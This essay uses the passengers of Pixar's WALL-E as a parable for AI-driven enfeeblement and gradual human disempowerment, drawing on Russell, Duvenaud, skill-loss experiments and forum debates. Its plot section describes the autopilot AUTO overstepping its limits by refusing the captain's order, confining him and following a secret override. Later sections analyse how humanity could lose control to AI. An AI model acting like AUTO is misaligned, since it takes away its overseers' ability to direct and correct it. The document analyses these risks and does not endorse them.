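# WALL-E's passengers as a parable of comfortable disempowerment by AI

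## What the film shows

*WALL-E* is an animated science-fiction film from Pixar Animation Studios, directed by Andrew Stanton and released by Disney in June 2008. The title character is a small trash-compacting robot, the last one still working on Earth, which people have buried in garbage and left. The people live on a starliner, the Axiom, where machines have fed, carried and entertained them and their ancestors for seven centuries. They are soft and a little bored, and most of them have never stood up. Writers on artificial intelligence, including some researchers, have since used these passengers to illustrate what advanced machines could do to humanity while remaining helpful. How well the comparison fits depends on plot details that people tend to misremember.

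### The story

Buy n Large is a corporation that has taken over shops, banks, transport and eventually government. Around 2105, with Earth overrun by trash, it sends humanity into space on what it sells as a five-year cruise, while robots of WALL-E's model clean up. Stanton and Jim Reardon's screenplay, which Disney released as *wall e script*, includes the advertisement for the trip. It promises an automated crew on call around the clock and hoverchairs so that even Grandma can join in, so the chairs start out as a convenience for people who have trouble walking.

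By the time the audience meets the passengers, they all ride in hovering chairs that follow glowing lines on the floor. A holographic screen floats a few inches from each face. Two men gliding side by side talk to each other by video, neither aware that the other is next to him. One suggests hitting virtual golf balls into space, but the other says he did that yesterday. The passengers drink their lunch from cups. When the ship's computer announces that blue is the new red, they press a button and their jumpsuits turn blue.

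The captain has a grander room than the passengers but not much more to do. AUTO, an autopilot in the form of a ship's wheel with a single camera eye, steers the ship. The captain asks for a status report on seven systems, from the reactor core to the laundry, and the computer answers "unchanged" each time. Then he notices that it is 12:30 and that he has slept through the morning announcements, which he calls the one thing he gets to do on the ship. He winds the artificial sun back to dawn and wishes everybody good morning on day 255,642, the 700th anniversary of a cruise that was meant to last five years.

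A plant breaks the routine. WALL-E finds a seedling on Earth and gives it to EVE, a probe robot whose job is to look for plants, and a rocket carries her back to the Axiom with WALL-E clinging to the outside. Her arrival triggers a recorded message from the head of Buy n Large, Shelby Forthright, who congratulates the captain and explains that if he puts the plant in a machine called the holo-detector, the ship will fly itself home. But AUTO's assistant robot has taken the plant and soon loads it into an escape pod rigged to blow up.

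WALL-E and EVE get the plant back. The captain has spent the evening asking the computer to define "Earth", then "sea", then "dancing", and when EVE hands him the seedling he decides to go home. AUTO refuses, has the plant thrown down a garbage chute, and locks the captain in his quarters. The captain rewires a console, lures AUTO down with a projected image of the plant, and hangs on to AUTO's wheel as it thrashes. He stands up, seemingly for the first time in his life, and flips AUTO's switch to manual. The plant goes into the detector and the ship jumps to Earth. The passengers wobble down the gangways like toddlers and start a farm.

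### Directive A113

AUTO mutinies because of a human order. In 2110, just as the five years are running out, Forthright records a second message, for the autopilots alone. He tells them that the cleanup has failed, that rising toxicity has made life on Earth unsustainable, and that it will be easier for everyone to stay in space than to fix the problem. He then issues override directive A113, which tells the autopilots to go to full autopilot, take control of everything, and not return to Earth. He repeats the order not to return, puts on a gas mask and runs.

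Forthright's order not to return may not have been a bad decision in 2110. If the air really was poisonous, bringing the ships home would have killed people. The trouble is that he set no expiry date or test for ending the order, and named nobody who could revoke it. He also kept it secret, so no captain ever knew there was anything to revoke. The Axiom still sent probes to Earth every year to look for a reason to go back, and every year they found nothing. When one finally did find something, only AUTO, of everyone on board, knew that returning was both the ship's official purpose and forbidden.

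The captain orders AUTO to tell him what is classified, and AUTO obeys by playing Forthright's message, which orders it not to return to Earth. The captain has the computer date the message and points out that nearly 700 years have passed. He holds up the plant as living proof that Forthright was wrong. "Irrelevant, Captain," AUTO replies, and its logic is hard to fault. Forthright gave the order because he believed Earth was toxic, but he didn't make the order conditional on that, so new evidence about toxicity doesn't change what AUTO has been told to do. AUTO adds that the humans will survive on the Axiom. The captain shouts back that he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live.

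Shmoop's study guide *WALL-E Duty Quotes* raises a fair question about why the captain doesn't just order AUTO to go home if AUTO takes his orders. He does give that order a moment later, and AUTO refuses. AUTO had obeyed him about the secret message, so the refusal makes sense if Forthright's override outranks a captain wherever the two conflict. The captain has real authority, but it has a limit that no captain had discovered in 700 years.

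AUTO understands A113 perfectly well, so the film is a poor illustration of a machine that garbles its instructions, but a rather good one of a machine that follows them long after they have stopped making sense. Some accounts blame a misunderstanding. *Human crisis*, an essay on an Emory University course blog, quotes the order as a ban on returning *unless* life on Earth proves sustainable, and argues that AUTO misread ambiguous instructions. The word "unless" appears in neither the screenplay nor the finished film. An autopilot following the essay's version would also have set course for home, because a green plant is the kind of proof that clause requires. Pixar's own description of the character has AUTO determined to carry out a hidden mandate, whatever the consequences for those on board.

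### How Pixar arrived at the passengers

The passengers' bodies came from space medicine. In an interview from 2008, CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, the director recalled talking to a NASA adviser about disuse atrophy, the wasting of muscle and bone that sets in when a body has no gravity to work against. If engineers don't simulate gravity just right on a long voyage, the adviser told him, the bone goes and doesn't come back; people had joked that the crew would end up as one big blob. Stanton thought that was perfect. (CinemaBlend prints the adviser's name as John Hicks. He is James Hicks, a biologist at the University of California, Irvine, as UCI News' *‘WALL-E' and the professor* confirms.)

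Stanton first imagined the passengers as literal blobs. In early versions, the ship belonged to the Gels, boneless, legless, see-through green creatures who spoke gibberish and had a royal family, and WALL-E set off a robot uprising against them. The ending revealed that the Gels were what humans had become. *Pixar's Original WALL-E Ending Would Have Echoed Another Sci-Fi Classic* (Seibold, 2026) compares this twist to *Planet of the Apes*, as Stanton did. Stanton decided this was too bizarre and instead made the passengers what he called "big babies," people who had never grown up because nothing in their lives required it. Peter Gabriel, who co-wrote the closing song, gave him a scientific word for the idea, neoteny, which means keeping juvenile features into adulthood.

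The film keeps a trace of the original physiology. In his cheerful first message, Forthright warns that microgravity may have caused "some slight bone loss" and recommends a few laps of the jogging track. The captain looks down at his tiny legs and asks, "We have a jogging track?" Discover's *WALL-E's Right* noted that real astronauts also lose muscle and bone, more because of weightlessness than luxury. The story therefore attributes the passengers' most famous feature, their shape, to both helpful machines and weightlessness. A warning about automation based on their bodies relies partly on the hazards of spaceflight.

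In an earlier version, the captain wore his hat upside down. Stanton wanted him to seem unchallenged rather than stupid, because otherwise nobody would care about him. The finished film presents him that way. Early on, he can't work out how to open a book, but by that night he is under a console cross-connecting wires. He can still learn when he has a reason to, even though the ship has served its passengers for 700 years.

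Stanton spent much of 2008 telling interviewers that they had misread the film. When Christianity Today suggested that it was about fat, lazy consumers, he answered that this was the interviewer's interpretation and that he hadn't been trying to make a mean-spirited comment on consumerism. He told WORLD that he wasn't commenting on obesity either, and that he hadn't expected the environmental reading. He repeatedly described his theme as "irrational love defeats life's programming". By programming he meant the habits and routines that keep people from connecting with whoever is next to them, and he said distractions other than shopping and screens would have served the same purpose. In an interview that Disney supplied, Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’* (2008), he did concede that the film had come to match the headlines eerily.

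Viewers may read the film differently, but Stanton, its director, emphasizes the passengers' loss of each other. The turning point for John and Mary, the two passengers whom the film follows, comes when their screens go off and their hands touch by accident. Loss of skill and loss of control, which matter most to people worried about AI, are secondary for him. Still, he started from a question close to theirs. He told WORLD that he had asked himself what would happen if somebody took care of food, health care and everything else that people need to survive, and left them with a perpetual vacation. He described the result to Christianity Today as humanity being "victims of this system", which is kinder to the passengers than most people who cite them have been.

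### Four claims and two causes

As a parable about people and machines, the story contains four claims about the passengers. They are easy to confuse, but a person could accept any one of them and doubt the rest.

The captain's status report shows that the passengers are provided for. It lists seven systems, all unchanged. Nobody is hungry or cold, and there is no sign that anyone ever has been.

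They have also lost skills. John leans out of his chair to hand over an empty cup, falls, and lies helpless on his back while the traffic steers around him and a robot asks him to remain stationary. The captain has a milder form of the same trouble with the book. He reads "manual" as a name, Manuel, and tells it to relay its instructions. AI researchers call this kind of decline *enfeeblement*, in which humanity loses skills and the motive to learn because machines do the work. The loss of motive matters as much as the loss of skill. Mary has lived on the Axiom all her life but discovers its swimming pool only when her screen breaks.

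The main evidence that the passengers have lost control is the scene in which AUTO confines the captain to his quarters. The other passengers' lack of control is visible when the captain presses the holo-detector button. Their hoverchairs carry them out of their cabins asleep and line them up on deck, and they can do nothing to stop it, even though this happens during their own rescue. This report uses *comfortable disempowerment* to mean a state in which people's needs are met but they no longer decide what happens to them. It doesn't require enfeeblement, since a ship full of athletes and engineers would be in the same position if AUTO controlled the ship and refused to give up that control.

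Finally, the film claims that the passengers can recover. The captain stands, the crowd watching on the big screens gasps and cheers, and soon passengers are getting to their feet all over the deck. This is the film's least supported claim. It is hard to reconcile with Hicks telling Stanton that lost bone doesn't come back, and enough of a test audience doubted it that Pixar used the end credits to show the colony doing well.

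The passengers' loss of control has two causes, which the film never separates. One is comfort, which over the centuries left people with no wish to steer the ship and no habit of asking who did. The other is A113, a single secret order by which a frightened executive gave the autopilot full control in 2110. Comfort clearly affects the captain, who is nervous when he first hears that the ship might go home and privately relieved when it looks like a false alarm. Yet without the order, he would only have had to put a plant in a machine, and the Axiom would have flown home by itself.

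The portraits of former captains on the cabin wall show AUTO behind every one, a little closer each generation. Under the same order not to return to Earth, a less comfortable crew might have been curious enough to ask about this centuries sooner. They would not have needed a cleverer plan than the captain's, because the switch that turns AUTO off is on AUTO's own column, within reach of anyone standing up.

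## The warning about dependence and lost skill

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote one of AI's main textbooks, gives the fullest version of the warning. In May 2023 he told CNN that robots have taken over running civilization on the film's spaceships, so people have no incentive to learn how to run it themselves and become "infantilized and enfeebled". Russell thinks civilization already leans this way and that general-purpose AI, which could quickly learn almost anything a person can do, would massively accelerate the tendency. People would come to depend on the machines and then lose "the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything", which he called another form of catastrophe.

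The film gives two causes for the passengers' loss of control, their comfort and AUTO's secret order, but Russell's warning here is only about comfort. That makes it harder to answer, because a better autopilot wouldn't help. Russell has worked for years on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves, and he brought up *WALL-E* as a worry that would remain even if that work succeeded. He asked on CNN what would happen to people's motivation if AI systems were safe and beneficial and produced everything people benefit from.

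Russell had already made the same point with an older story, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). He discussed it with the podcaster Sam Harris in 2016 and returned to it in 2020 in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. In the story, everyone is looked after, nobody has a useful job, and people pass the time with lectures. Russell lists a future in which people have lost their purpose as a disaster, alongside nuclear war and climate change.

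In WALL-E, the Axiom runs smoothly for 700 years, so its passengers' ignorance has no practical consequences. In Forster's story, the Machine breaks down, nobody understands it well enough to repair it, and the people who live inside it die.

### How the skills would go

Programming is an example of the process Russell has in mind. Machines become better at writing code than most people, and employers use them for it. Learning to code then pays less than it used to, so fewer students do it. That leads to fewer courses and, a generation later, fewer people who could teach them. Eventually, the few people who still look at the code can't write it themselves or tell whether the machine has written it well. The skill is lost even though nobody has acted foolishly and the machine has followed every instruction.

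At that last stage, people who have lost the skill to do a task can also lose control of the machines that do it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes in its overview of AI risks how people hand over more and more tasks until they no longer know how to do them, at which point they may be unable to shut the machines down. The film's characters avoid this problem because the Axiom can fly itself home. If the captain had needed to navigate, switching AUTO off would have done him little good.

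In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years becoming competent, or roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so people who have lived. He told 80,000 Hours that they did it because things would have fallen apart otherwise. He thinks societies reward learning with grades, honours and Nobel Prizes mostly because competence was useful. If it stops being useful, he expects the culture of learning could decay very rapidly unless people act to protect it.

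Russell's proposed remedy is a machine that sometimes withholds help. Its only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, and it starts out uncertain about what they are. In the long run, people don't want to become feeble and dependent, so a machine that served them properly would sometimes hold back, as parents do when they decide a child can tie her own shoelaces.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) points out that current assistants rarely refuse a request except on safety grounds. Having an assistant tell customers to do their own work is a sensible idea, but a company that did this would risk losing them to one that didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI offer learning modes meant to build understanding, but these are optional, and people in a hurry are the least likely to choose them.

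The comparison with parents raises another difficulty, because the parent decides when the child is ready. A machine in that role would choose which skills people ought to keep, so it might cure enfeeblement while taking another decision away from them. Russell says the machine should step in only to the extent that human autonomy survives, but that condition is hard to apply when a passenger who can walk asks for a hoverchair.

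### Would people learn anyway?

The weakest step in Russell's argument is the assumption that people stop learning when it is no longer useful. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, shares Russell's fear but doubts this assumption. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained why he had gone into education instead of joining another AI lab. He said he was most afraid that humanity would end up "on the side" while machines carried on without it, as in *WALL-E* or *Idiocracy*, a 2006 comedy about a society that has grown stupid.

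Karpathy wants to build the equivalent of an excellent private tutor for every subject. He had such a tutor for Korean, who could tell after a short conversation what he understood and what he didn't, and from then on gave him only material that was neither too easy nor too hard. He argues that most people give up on learning because they keep getting material at the wrong level. With the right material, he thinks, they will learn for pleasure even when no job requires it, much as they go to the gym although machines now do the heavy lifting.

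The underlying disagreement is about human nature. Karpathy is betting that people have always admired ability and always will, and he cites aristocrats and the ancient Greeks, who used their freedom from work to cultivate themselves. Russell told 80,000 Hours that scientific curiosity is not natural. A child raised by wolves doesn't try to learn physics, and it took thousands of years of culture to produce people who do.

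The gym comparison partly supports each of them. Systematic training has made some people far stronger than almost anyone was a century ago, as Patel remarked, even though they don't need the strength. Many other people never exercise. If learning goes the same way, some people would become astonishingly educated and many would resemble the passengers. That would still be enough to keep knowledge alive, which is better than the outcome Forster imagined.

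Patel also asked whether this education would keep humanity in charge of AI. Karpathy answered that in the long term it is "a bit of a losing game". He expects a transitional period in which well-educated people can follow what the machines do and contribute to it, after which knowledge might become a kind of sport. So his plan addresses the passengers' loss of skill, but it addresses their loss of control only for a while.

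Other writers use the film more loosely. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) used "Wall-E syndrome" to mean the fear that people will rely on technology for even the simplest tasks, while admitting that it isn't a real condition. Its evidence is that nobody remembers phone numbers any more. The writer was only half convinced, since people would still know how to read and write if Google vanished. The writer took more seriously the possibility that AI might keep everyone so healthy and happy that they wouldn't notice when it was too late to change course. That could happen even if people didn't become unfit like the film's passengers.

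The film also appears in DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk*, which uses it to explain enfeeblement. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), places enfeeblement among systemic risks, which come from the way AI fits into society and don't require any single system to misbehave.

Armon Dadgar, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, argued on the news site GeekWire in 2026 that people already live in a "WALL-E economy". He means social media, food delivery and betting apps, which sell convenience or vice and leave their users lonelier and poorer. He says AI will make these products better at influencing people, and he wants society to treat them as it came to treat cigarettes, by changing attitudes first and then regulating. His evidence is thin, since he acknowledges that correlation isn't causation and then says it's reasonably safe to blame the phones.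 But he worries most that people are losing touch with each other, which is closer to Stanton's theme than Russell's concern with competence is.

### What happens when the assistant goes away

Researchers can test whether people who rely on AI do worse without it, though not over the 700 years depicted in WALL-E. Liu and colleagues did this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some alone and others with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given every answer in advance. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had worked alone solved 74% of these, while people who had been given the assistant solved 57%.

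That gap is probably too big. To weed out people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But someone who can't do fractions can get three right by asking GPT-5. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, so the AI group kept its weakest members.

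Liu and colleagues noticed this and repeated the experiment with 667 new people, whom they screened on three easy problems before any assistant appeared. This time people scored 71% after AI help and 77% without it. On a three-problem test, that gap is about one extra failure for every five or six people. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but a difference that small could easily be chance. An effect of this size after about 15 minutes is worth knowing, though it is much less alarming than the first result.

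Most of the harm appeared among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they hadn't used it at all scored 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help from AI. The most likely explanation is that the non-users were better at fractions or more determined to begin with. Similar differences could also account for part of the gap between hints and answers.

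Trials in which researchers choose the type of help are more informative. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor on about a thousand high-school students. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to the basic version raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17% compared with students who had never had it. In a review of such studies, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) notes that a second version, which guided students through the work, largely removed this harm. The tutor's design clearly matters, but even with the guided version, students scored only about as well on the exam as those who had never had the tutor.

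A trial Anthropic published in 2026 bears on a separate question, whether people can still judge a machine's work. The company, which sells AI that writes code, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn a programming library that was new to them. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with an AI assistant averaged 50% and those without averaged 67%. Anthropic describes this as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score. The assistant saved around two minutes, a difference that may have been due to chance. The widest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which people need to be able to do to supervise a machine that writes code.

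People may also not notice what they have missed. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 people who had an AI assistant in a game with 100 who didn't. The assistant helped the first group a great deal while they had it. In later rounds without it, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success higher than the second group rated theirs.

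### Losing a skill and never gaining one

These experiments mostly measure missed learning. As Trattner points out, doing worse than people who practised is different from doing worse than you did before. Missed learning may be more relevant to the parable than lost skill, because the passengers grew up on a ship where nobody needed to know how to run it, so they never learned.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had just begun routinely using software to flag suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They compared only procedures done without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least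 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after, a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The study wasn't a randomized trial, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the main criticisms of it. The two sets of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become less skilled. The reported fall did survive a statistical adjustment for some differences between the groups. Even so, a single before-and-after comparison of 19 doctors is a reason to run a better study, but weak support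 for a theory about civilization.

Aviation has a longer record. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that pilots who fly highly automated aircraft still remember how to handle the controls but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The Axiom's captain, by contrast, can barely stand but works out how to trick AUTO in an evening. If pilots are a guide, the film exaggerates the physical decline and understates the mental decline.

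There is also good evidence of people improving their skills with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a preregistered trial with 968 participants in which people practised expressing empathy while an AI system assessed and coached them. They improved on most measures by nearly one standard deviation, enough to lift an average person above roughly five-sixths of the original group. The AI commented on work that people did themselves, whereas in the fractions experiments it could do the work for them.

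The evidence on older technologies also looks reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators got better at arithmetic operations and problem-solving. Another meta-analysis, covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked everyday technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though healthier people may simply use more technology. The usual reply is that calculator users still decide what to calculate, while a language model can take over the thinking as well. Margondai and colleagues consider this hypothesis plausible but weakly supported so far, which seems fair.

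A 15-minute experiment can't settle whether using AI erodes skill, because people might learn to use the tools better, teachers might change what they ask for, or the effects might build up over years. The closest thing to long-term evidence is a working paper, summarized by Trattner, in which Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. After the students took up AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. Students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the result depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike.

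Even this study doesn't test Russell's central step. The Chinese students still had to pass an entrance exam, which gave them a strong reason to learn. Russell's prediction is about people who have lost that reason and most of their teachers. In a trial, people with and without AI live in the same economy, where skills still earn money and there are still people to teach them.

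## Gradual disempowerment compared with the film

People could keep all their skills and still lose control if nobody needed them to use those skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen to humanity as a whole without any AI rebelling. A shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared the same year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

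### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, at least compared with how badly they could treat them. People bring some of this about deliberately, by voting, complaining, and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of it comes from institutions' dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Companies need workers, armies need soldiers, and governments need officials to carry out orders and taxpayers with income to tax. Institutions that treat all these people badly enough stop working.

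AI offers a substitute for each of the roles people play in institutions. Once the substitute is cheaper and better, institutions can do without people, and people's deliberate control over them weakens too. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. People without jobs can't strike. They can still vote, but the government they elect may have little room to act if AI companies provide its revenue and AI systems do its work.

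Competition is enough to cause this even if nobody wants it. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of surgery in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. Once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate is putting patients' lives at unnecessary risk. Duvenaud compares it to letting a child perform the operation on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Hospitals would therefore stop using human surgeons, even in a society that loves them.

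In the case of the state, each step could lead to the next. Suppose a country pays for its schools, hospitals and army mostly by taxing wages. Companies replace workers with AI, so revenue from wage taxes falls, and taxes on AI profits make up the difference. The government can now fund itself with half the population unemployed, and educating them no longer raises revenue. They live on government payments and protest when ministers cut them, but without jobs they can't apply pressure by striking. Robots police the protest and, unlike human officers, won't refuse orders out of sympathy. When the AI companies ask for looser rules on replacing the remaining workers, the government agrees, partly because a neighbouring country already has. Revenue from wage taxes falls again, while the country continues to hold elections every four years.

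In this example, losing economic power causes people to lose political power, which then causes them to lose more economic power. Culture can reinforce this cycle if the companies spend some of their profits on persuading the public that the changes are progress.

Culture is the least developed part of the theory, though. Duvenaud argues that harmful ideas used to die out with the groups that held them. His example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. He expects machines to produce more and more of the culture, increasingly for each other, with nothing to keep it good for people. When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model in 2025, so many users had grown attached to it that the company backed down. Duvenaud first offered this as an example of the process, then conceded that it wasn't disempowerment in itself, because people got the model they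 wanted.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who still have most of the money will decide what sells, even if AI writes all the books. Duvenaud replies that human customers might become a tiny niche in a much larger machine economy. He may be right, but his reply makes the cultural argument depend heavily on the economic one.

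### Being needed

Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because free, educated people made their countries richer and stronger. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

He borrows a story about Prussia from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI. In the 1700s, Prussia began educating ordinary people because armies with muskets, which needed many trained men, were beating knights and badly armed peasants. The elites disliked the idea, but military competition forced it on them. If ordinary people gained their standing because armies needed them, they could lose it once machines fight better than they do.

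History only partly supports Duvenaud's claim. Landowners needed serfs and planters needed slaves, yet they treated them terribly, so being needed doesn't guarantee decent treatment. The claim works better as one about minimum treatment, since rulers have to keep the people they depend on alive. His Prussian story is also more about soldiers than workers. That is consistent with the theory, because AI could replace soldiers too, but it suggests that mass unemployment alone might do less political damage than the theory predicts.

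Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on its people's work. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly off something other than that work. In Saudi Arabia, as Duvenaud describes it, the princes' many cousins hold comfortable make-work jobs and lose them if they cause trouble. Norway also grew rich on oil, but it already had a strong democratic government, which shared the money with the public. Norway is evidence that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they could survive without workers, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

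### The Axiom has no competitors

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, never mentions *WALL-E*, and it warns of a much worse ending than an endless cruise, since the loss of human influence could plausibly lead to extinction. But the passengers make a good test case because they are about as unneeded as people can be. Nobody on the Axiom works, fights or pays taxes, and AUTO would steer just as well without them. Duvenaud says he wouldn't be very scared of a machine government that still needed people. AUTO's government doesn't need them, yet the passengers have been fed for 700 years.

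The passengers are safe because the Axiom has no competitors. Buy n Large had absorbed the shops and the government before the ship left, and nobody else wants the ship's fuel. If a hundred starliners were racing each other for scarce fuel, a ship that stopped heating its cabins would have more fuel for its engines and reach the next supply first. Over 700 years, the ships that kept their passengers warm would fall behind, even if most of the autopilots were devoted to their passengers.

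The film first shows that its passengers are provided for, but under gradual disempowerment people may not stay that way. Duvenaud expects a perhaps long period that looks like the film, in which goods and services get cheaper and everyone enjoys "luxury apartments" while the machine economy keeps growing. He thinks the danger comes later, when the economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. A family living quietly on an acre would then be using resources that could run millions of virtual minds, and the rest of society might see the family as "criminally decadent".

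Wiblin doubted this. He said people would surely have made an agreement by then reserving part of the Earth for themselves, and machines with a whole solar system to use would hardly need that land. Duvenaud asked who the agreement would be with. He compared people to monkeys living beside a growing city, who might be safe if a single government decided to protect their forest. But if the city grows one plot at a time, somebody eventually owns the land next door and wants to expand.

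Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, but this also frightens him because a bad arrangement could become permanent. Buy n Large illustrates that fear fairly well. By ending competition everywhere, it kept the passengers fed but also let one frightened executive decide for all of them.

He admits that this part is fuzzy and that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever. Still, he puts the chance of losing almost everything he values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. That figure is his judgment rather than the output of a model, and it also covers faster disasters, such as an AI takeover or a coup.

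The theory of gradual disempowerment doesn't require people to lose their skills, as the film's passengers famously did. The surgeon in Duvenaud's example can be as good as ever. People don't have to become passive either. Duvenaud expects many of the unemployed to become full-time activists, whom he compares to baby birds cheeping for the same food, because if everyone lives on a government income, the only way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay your group more.

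Wiblin asked why people with endless free time and AI assistants would lose power, since they sound like formidable protesters. Duvenaud answered that they would lose it because they were formidable. A government can tolerate road blockades when most people have to be at work on Monday, but not when 30 or 40% of the population can block roads every day. Wiblin still wasn't sure that the pressure on governments would be strong enough to defeat people who had money and an interest in defending their rights. The film's passengers would never trouble a government this way, and they are much easier to look after.

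The film and the theory are most alike in how they depict loss of control. The captain resembles another of Duvenaud's examples, the English monarch, who once held absolute power but became a figurehead as Parliament and other bodies took over the decisions. The captain has the best cabin and makes the morning announcements, but he can also switch AUTO off, and he regains control in an evening. The theory has no equivalent switch, because by that stage machines run thousands of companies and ministries, and turning them off would also shut down whatever feeds people. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of control effectively irreversible.

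The order of events differs too. In the film, an executive hands over control in a single message, and the passengers decline afterwards. In the real future Duvenaud thinks most likely, people slowly lose their connection to government and the army, and then a person or an AI quickly seizes power. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose control even without that seizure of power.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argued that people whose AI systems truly served them would ask whether they were losing power, and the systems would tell them how to stop it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. He is doubtful because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as with a world war, and because governments may not let citizens have AI that would help them organize against the government. A defender of the paper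 imagined an AI confirming that its user was being disempowered, explaining that it couldn't lawfully help, and offering mental health advice instead. Similarly, when the Axiom's captain asks AUTO about the secret order, AUTO answers honestly but still won't take him home.

### What happened to the aristocrats

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, made the best-known objection two days after the paper came out. Replying to Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, he pointed out that aristocrats lost influence in the Industrial Revolution without necessarily becoming worse off, and that most other people gained. He argued that humans could likewise lose relative power and still live well by trading with AI systems. He added that the AI systems might matter morally, so people should let them grow up and pursue their own goals,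 as they do with children.

The arithmetic supports his view. Duvenaud talks about a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people received only 1% of it, their income would still be ten times what it is now.

Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what people would have to trade once machines did everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, and could live off land, shares and savings as retirees do. He said the law would protect them, just as it already protects each person from everyone else, who together could easily rob or kill them. Turner doubted that human law could bind a superintelligent machine any more than chimpanzees could have made a law to keep humans out of their forest. He also pointed out that if AI systems invested better than people did, they would eventually own nearly everything.

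None of the paper's authors replied in that exchange, but Duvenaud discussed the same history in his interview. He said, without giving figures, that as far as he understands, the English aristocracy ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became far richer, even though the aristocrats had owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge had already used the aristocrats to argue for the opposite conclusion from Barnett's. Millidge notes that aristocrats had the wealth to provide the enormous investment industry needed, yet lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Their wealth was in farmland, while most of the growth went to factories and railways, many of which newcomers built up from a small loan. It is hard to buy a share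 of everything when the most valuable things don't exist yet. Duvenaud's modern example is that in 2025 an ordinary person who expected AI to be the next big thing couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI directly.

When Millidge's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, around 2% of its population, and far fewer than 2% of Europeans live off inherited land today. The other heirs didn't necessarily end up poor, since many may have found work, but a few who are still rich can't show how noble heirs fared on average.

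The analogy is weakest when it comes to finding work. A nobleman who lost his estate could become a lawyer or marry a manufacturer's daughter. Duvenaud similarly argues that people can now relax a little about politics because they could earn a living again if they lost everything, which they couldn't do in the future he describes. Barnett is right that losing relative power needn't make anyone poorer, but people in that future would have much less to fall back on if the law stopped protecting their property.

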